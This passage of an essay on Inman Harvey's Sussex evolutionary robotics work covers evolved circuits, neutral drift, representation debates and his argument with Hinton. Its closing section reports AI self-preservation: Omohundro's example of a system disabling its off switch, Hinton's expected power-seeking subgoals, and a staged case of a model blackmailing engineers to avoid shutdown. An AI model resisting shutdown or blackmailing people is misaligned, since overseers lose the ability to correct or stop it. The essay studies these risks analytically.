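He then looked for cells whose outputs he could hold constant without harming the circuit, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, but the circuit got worse when he held their outputs constant. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers normally try to exclude.

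The circuit depended on its surroundings, much as the gantry controllers had depended on daylight. It worked across the roughly 10°C range that the chip had experienced during evolution, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, though another member of the population was almost perfect there. Further evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. Thompson planned to test future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, which, like Jakobi's remedy, would deliberately vary whatever a controller should not depend on.

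### Improvement after convergence

As in the 1993 robot run, the genotypes had become nearly alike before the score began to rise, and the circuits then kept improving for thousands of generations. *Through the Labyrinth Evolution Finds a Way* (Harvey and Thompson, 1996) explains this using neutral networks, which are sets of genotypes that all have the same fitness and are linked by single mutations.

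A genotype of 1,800 bits has 1,800 neighbours that differ from it in one bit. If none of them is better, a population that stays at that genotype cannot improve by a single mutation. But suppose a mutation changes the operation of a cell that has no influence on the output. The score stays the same, so selection does not remove the mutation, and by chance it may spread through the population. The new genotype also has 1,800 neighbours, and all of them except the original genotype were previously two mutations away. Most will perform no better, but if one of them connects the altered cell to the rest of the circuit, the cell's new operation can affect the output. A population can drift through many such changes without losing fitness, until it is one mutation away from an improvement that would originally have taken many.

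Thompson's circuit had plenty of room for this, because the outputs of 68 of its 100 cells could be frozen without affecting its behaviour. The run also shows directly that a converged population can keep improving for a long time. It is much weaker evidence that neutral drift was the reason, because it was one run on one chip, with no comparison in which the program rejected neutral mutations. "Equal fitness" also meant only that a noisy five-second test detected no difference. Some cells had effects too small for Thompson's tests to detect individually, so part of what looked like drift may have been a very slow rise in fitness.

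A stronger version of the idea is that a population on a neutral network moves towards places where good mutations are more common. In a later Sussex experiment, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea measured the fitness of offspring from the best individual in each generation, during a period of another evolutionary run when fitness was level. They found no trend towards more offspring that were fitter, or towards fewer that were less fit. This does not refute the simpler idea, which needs drift only to bring new mutations within reach, but it suggests that such drift does not tend to make good mutations more likely.

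### Could the methods handle larger controllers?

*Evolutionary Robotics: the Sussex Approach*, a 1997 overview by Harvey and colleagues, covered simulated robots, simulated animals that evolved together, real robots run by software, and one whose controller had evolved directly in hardware. The range was impressive, but the controllers were small. The controller for Jakobi's junction task had about ten artificial neurons, and the example network he published for the triangle task had 47.

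In 1996 Cliff, a member of the group, and the roboticist Maja Matarić gave one of the clearest statements of the scaling objection. They pointed out that evolution on real robots is slow. A run by Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada had taken 65 hours to evolve a Khepera that avoided collisions, and more interesting behaviour might need thousands or even millions of generations. Cliff and Matarić argued that simulation would not save time for complex robots, because the simulators would be too slow to run or too hard to build.

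Jakobi replied that how much work a minimal simulation takes depends only on how complex the robot's necessary interactions with the world are, however complicated the robot and its behaviour may be. His junction task could be extended to a large maze, with a series of lights to signal the route, and the simulator would hardly change. He had also used a minimal simulation to evolve walking and obstacle avoidance for an eight-legged robot. He thought it was too early to say whether future robots would need more complex interactions, but pointed to research on insects, which often achieve complex behaviour through simple interactions.

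This answers the worry about simulators well, but it leaves open whether evolution could find the larger controllers. Jakobi did not evolve a robot for the large maze, and he acknowledged that such behaviour would be extremely complicated compared with what anyone could then evolve. The networks and genetic algorithm of 1994 had already failed on his own triangle task. None of these experiments came close to testing the 1992 prediction by Cliff and colleagues that evolution would probably replace hand design for robots like these.

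With minimal simulations, a human designer also had to take back some of the work, deciding in advance which features of the world a controller could use. Jakobi accepted that evolution could then not exploit features that nobody had thought of, and he gave Thompson's circuit as an example of what would be lost.

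## Cognition, representation and the risks of AI

Harvey also wanted to use robots to study minds, and small controllers were an advantage for that purpose, though a weakness for building useful robots. Harvey, Di Paolo, Rachel Wood, Matt Quinn and Elio Tuci explained why in their 2005 paper on minimal cognition, which means abilities such as perception and learning in their simplest forms.

Their case rested largely on the assumptions that designers build into their models, which they called prejudices. Someone who designs a model of vision by hand will probably give it separate parts for seeing, deciding and acting, so the finished model can't show whether a mind needs those parts. Evolution starts from a task and a set of simple neurons, so the experimenter builds in fewer assumptions and has more control over them. The gantry robot that distinguished a triangle from a rectangle using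 two patches of brightness is the kind of result they had in mind, since few designers would have thought of that method.

In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, a chapter that began as a 2002 conference paper, Harvey called this approach "philosophy of mind with a screwdriver". A working robot is an existence proof, because if a machine made entirely of known parts shows foresight, then foresight needs no further ingredient. Harvey accepted that people and animals might produce foresight by a different mechanism. He also thought robots had an advantage over thought experiments, because a robot built on a careless assumption may not work. The proof depends on agreement that the robot's behaviour counts as foresight, which a sceptic can always deny.

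One of the three examples in the 2005 paper was Di Paolo's work on inverted vision. He evolved simulated robots to approach a light and to keep their neurons' activity within a middle range. A neuron's connections changed only when its activity left that range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which had never happened during evolution. The robots at first turned away from the light, but the swap also pushed their neurons' activity out of range, so the connections began to change. In some robots they kept changing until the robot approached the light again, an ability that was a by-product of selection for stability.

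Harvey and colleagues had presented the programme at a seminar in Lisbon in November 2002. The organisers were sympathetic, but they wrote in *Embodied and Situated Cognition* that this whole style of research took much inspiration from biology and had produced "very little work of consequence to the natural sciences". Existence proofs are open to that complaint because they show what is possible but not what happens in an actual ant.

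### Learning without changing the connections

Existence proofs are most useful against claims that something is necessary. In *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003) tested whether learning requires changes to the strengths, or weights, of a neural network's connections, using a simulated robot whose weights stayed fixed throughout its life. Artificial neural networks usually learn by changing their weights, so it is easy to assume that they must.

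The robot had to find a reward zone, using a light as a landmark. In some environments it had to move towards the light to reach the zone, and in others it had to move away. Because the right direction varied, the robot could not inherit it and had to learn from experience which kind of environment it was in, then move accordingly.

Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer had studied an earlier version of this task in 1994. They had used separate modules, designed by hand for particular behaviours, and a reinforcement signal supplied from outside. Tuci and colleagues used neither. They evolved a single network of "leaky-integrator" neurons, which in their usual form follow the equation

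τ dy/dt = −y + I + Σ wσ(y′ + θ).

Here y is the neuron's activity, I is its input from the sensors, and the sum adds the signals from other neurons, each multiplied by a weight w. For each sending neuron, y′ is its activity, θ is its bias, and σ is a curve that keeps its output between 0 and 1. The constant τ sets how slowly the receiving neuron responds. With no input, that neuron's activity falls to about 37% of its starting value after time τ. Evolution sets the weights and constants, and only the activities change during the robot's life.

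With a leak alone, the memory would soon fade, but feedback can preserve it. In a much simpler example, a unit M is either on or off. At each moment it adds up three signals: 2 if M is already on, 2 if the robot is crossing the reward zone in bright light, and −3 if the robot is crossing it in dim light. M is on when the total is at least 1. One crossing in bright light switches M on, and its own signal of 2 then keeps it on. If M is on, a crossing in dim light brings the total to −1 and switches it off. If M makes the robot approach the light when on and avoid it when off, the robot will behave differently after different experiences, although these three numbers never change.

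In the real experiment, nobody assigned this job to any neuron. Evolution produced a network that combined learned behaviour with immediate reactions. One such network is enough to refute the claim that learning requires changing weights. How often evolution finds one affects how practical the method is, but not this conclusion. In *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots*, Di Paolo also treated the result as a challenge to the usual view, although he was studying connections that do change.

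The robot only chose between two strategies that evolution had prepared for it, which limits what the experiment shows about learning in general. In 2008 Eduardo Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer partly addressed this limitation with fixed-weight networks that had to associate food with any temperature in a continuous range. Large language models, now a more familiar case, can pick up a new pattern from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed.

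Changing weights can still be a good way to learn. In direct comparisons, robots with adaptive connections coped better when their sensors or surroundings changed after evolution had finished.

### Who is using the representation?

Many cognitive scientists would say that M represents the fact that the reward is near the light. Harvey had objected to this way of talking since his doctoral years. In *Untimed and Misrepresented*, which the *AISB Quarterly* published in 1996, Harvey (1992) complained that research on neural networks was still shaped by the picture of the brain as a computer.

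Harvey thought one result was that researchers neglected time. Most networks either updated all their units in step or updated one at random. He wanted each connection to have its own delay, of any length. He pointed out that clocked networks, which people regarded as the simple case, need elaborate machinery to keep many scattered parts in step. Thompson's clockless circuit later provided a physical example for this argument.

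The other result was confusion about representation. Harvey's test was to complete the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". A symbol stands for something only when someone uses it to refer to that thing for someone else, and the two share a convention. In the West, people beckon by bending a raised forefinger towards themselves, while in Turkey they hold a hand flat and flap it downwards. Each gesture means "come here" only to people who know the custom. In a computer program, a variable called pop_size passes the test easily, because the programmer uses it to represent the size of a population to herself and other users.

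The internal units of a trained network come with no such convention. Harvey allowed that one can still speak of representations in the network, provided one divides it into parts and treats them as communicating with one another. But there are usually many ways to divide it, and the choice determines which part represents what to which other part. One observer might separate the unit M from the motors and treat M as signalling the reward's location to them. Another might group M with the motors, in which case the signal this group receives indicates only whether the zone is bright or dim.

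Harvey therefore concluded that representations are not needed, though he allowed that talking about them might be useful in some cases, to be identified by experiment. Here he borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between problems that can be broken into parts and problems in which many processes act at once and their interaction is its own simplest description. Harvey saw no reason to assume in advance that all of the brain could be broken into parts. He noted that in primates, the relay station between the retina and the visual cortex receives more fibres from the cortex than from the retina, which is hard to reconcile with a one-way chain of messages.

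This is a good demand for clarity, and Harvey was not alone in making it. In a book reviewed by the psychologist François Tonneau, the philosopher William Ramsey found widespread confusion over the word "representation" in cognitive science. But Harvey may have given the observer too much freedom. If evolution shaped one part of a brain to produce a signal and another part to act on it, then natural selection has already determined a Q and an S, and an observer who divides the brain differently has missed something. Another weakness is that Harvey's alternative, thinking of the brain as a dynamical system whose parts continuously affect each other over time, was by his own description also a metaphor. In *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, Eliasmith (2003) criticised the dynamical approach in general for relying on a favourite metaphor as heavily as the approaches it opposed.

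The best-known objection came from Andy Clark, a former Sussex colleague, and Josefa Toribio. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), they argued that critics of representation had chosen convenient examples. A robot following a wall can sense the wall, but someone planning next year's holiday, or wondering what would have happened if they had missed a train, cannot sense what they are thinking about. Clark and Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". They also applied the term to cases where an agent must respond to an abstract property, such as being valuable, shared by things with no common physical appearance.

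Harvey's chapter on rationality suggests a two-part reply. First, taking account of what is absent is older than human thought. The flower *Malvastrum rotundifolium* turns overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and some plants need only a couple of days to learn a new direction. Second, Harvey held that people became able to reason about absent situations when they acquired language, and that "the language of thought is language". Words meet his test for representation because a person uses them to represent something to another person, or to themselves. He can therefore agree with Clark and Toribio that planning a holiday involves representations, while denying that these are hidden symbols in the brain.

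That works best at the two ends of the scale. It is less convincing for an animal that remembers where it hid its food and returns when it is hungry. The animal does more than the flower, but it has no words to serve as representations.

In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami proposed a way to measure representation in such cases. They defined representations as internal models of the environment that can guide an agent even without sensory information. Their measure, R, is the information that an agent's internal state carries about the world beyond what its sensors currently provide. If the two kinds of environment in the earlier example are equally common, and the sensors do not distinguish them at a given moment, a reliable M has an R of one bit. The researchers evolved networks to sort objects into categories and found that R rose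 as the networks adapted.

In 1992 Harvey had written that he would remain puzzled until he saw an alternative definition clearly laid out. This article provided one, and the journal printed "Communicated by Inman Harvey" at its head. The definition gives a definite answer without naming a Q or an S, though researchers still have to choose which features of the world to look for. On Harvey's stricter usage, R measures a correlation, and whether to call that a representation is partly a choice of words.

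Harvey (2008) argued in *Misrepresentations* that people were using the word "representation" in several incompatible senses and wasting time as a result. He recommended "linguistic hygiene", and said that artificial life would still have real problems to tackle afterwards. He returned to the subject in a 2011 guest lecture, which Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014) lists as "Metaphorical homunculi: we don't really have little men inside our heads".

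### The argument with Hinton

One target of the 1992 paper was a chapter on distributed representations that Hinton had written with James McClelland and David Rumelhart. Harvey complained that it never specified what represented something to what, although readers could make sense of it by assuming that each layer of a network represented things to the next. The chapter was about spreading a memory over many cells, an idea that Hinton credits Harvey with giving him as a teenager. Harvey did not dispute the idea and objected only to the vocabulary.

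In the University of Sussex obituary, Hinton describes his forty-year argument with Harvey as one between reinforcement learning and backpropagation, but doesn't give the reasoning on either side. The 1992 paper contains some of Harvey's. He thought the computer metaphor favoured networks in which signals travel one way, and that backpropagation helped to sustain this view by treating the backward flow of errors as separate from the forward flow of signals. A method that needs only a score for behaviour can also shape a network with loops and odd delays, or a chip whose physics nobody can write down.

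The drawback, as in the lamp example, is that a score doesn't show which connection is at fault, and this matters far more in a network with a million connections than in one with four. Hinton was right about which method could train very large networks. But the two methods that the friends set against each other turned out to work well together. Developers now usually train a language model first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, and use backpropagation to calculate the changes in both stages.

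### Tools that could not care less

Harvey's last major paper on AI, *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), treated neural networks more favourably. It divided AI techniques into two camps. He called the first "GOFAIstic", after "good old-fashioned AI", which treats thinking as computation. The second was cybernetic, or inspired by artificial life, and he credited it with making deep learning possible.

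He then argued that a similar but unnoticed divide ran through the way people framed the problems, and that here the computational camp had won almost completely. Whatever techniques developers used, in his view, they were building tools for people, and tools have "no agency or motivations of their own". He acknowledged that AI brought risks to society as well as immense benefits. But on the fear of robots taking over, he concluded that the blame for the risks lay exclusively with human users, since "the robots could not care less".

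His earlier work suggests why he thought so. In Harvey's account of evolution, creatures have wants because their ancestors had to find food and avoid harm to survive and reproduce. Words such as "goal" and "desire" belong first to living things, whose primary goal is survival, and one should extend them to machines only with caution. A language model has no comparable history. This argument applies to most AI built so far, but not necessarily to artificial creatures that had to compete for their own survival, which one would expect to find in Harvey's own field.

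He presented the case again at the 2024 Artificial Life conference, in a talk called "AI, Mortality and Existential Risk". His chapter on *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about a robot revolt, came out in English the same year. These are the latest writings on AI in the publication list that Harvey updated in July 2024.

Others have since made related arguments. *Instrumental succession* (2026) criticises much speculation about AI for assuming that machines will behave like evolved organisms, especially humans. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil review the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. The Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories of machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

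Hinton came to the opposite conclusion about the danger. Sara Brown of MIT Sloan says he left Google in May 2023 partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. In a later interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%. He expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, because these help with almost any other goal.

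The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, and it does not require a machine to want anything in Harvey's sense. Suppose that a system earns 1 point for completing a task and nothing for surviving, and that there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch without losing points, its expected score is 1. A system that picks the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, unless its designers have given it a reason not to.

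*Moral zombies*, a paper on why algorithms are not moral agents, argues that Omohundro's word "drive" is misleading because an algorithm feels no pull towards anything. That is probably right about the word, but the machine still disables the switch. In the scenario that *Extinction of the human species* describes, a very capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle and causes extinction because it is indifferent to whether people survive. Harvey's remark that the robots could not care less describes this danger rather well. Hinton proposes making them care. "We would very much like them to care about us," he says in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a newsletter article.

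The Sussex experiments give a reason to doubt that all the danger comes from users. The gantry robots had no motives in Harvey's sense, yet some chased reflections along the walls and one steered with the noise from a broken sensor. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but selection had favoured whatever raised the score. If a powerful system goes wrong in the same way, one can reasonably blame its builders, but its user may have done nothing wrong, and deciding who is to blame does not make the system easier to control.

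Hinton points to language models that have tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, researchers staged the situation in a fictional company and gave the model access to compromising emails. Reports from 2025 and 2026 of agents acting against their instructions show that a system built as a tool can work against the people it is meant to serve without any user asking it to, but not that it has motives of its own. A model might resist shutdown because it has inferred that shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task, or because it learned from human stories how a threatened machine behaves. The second explanation would fit Harvey's views better, but an agent with enough access could do the same damage either way.
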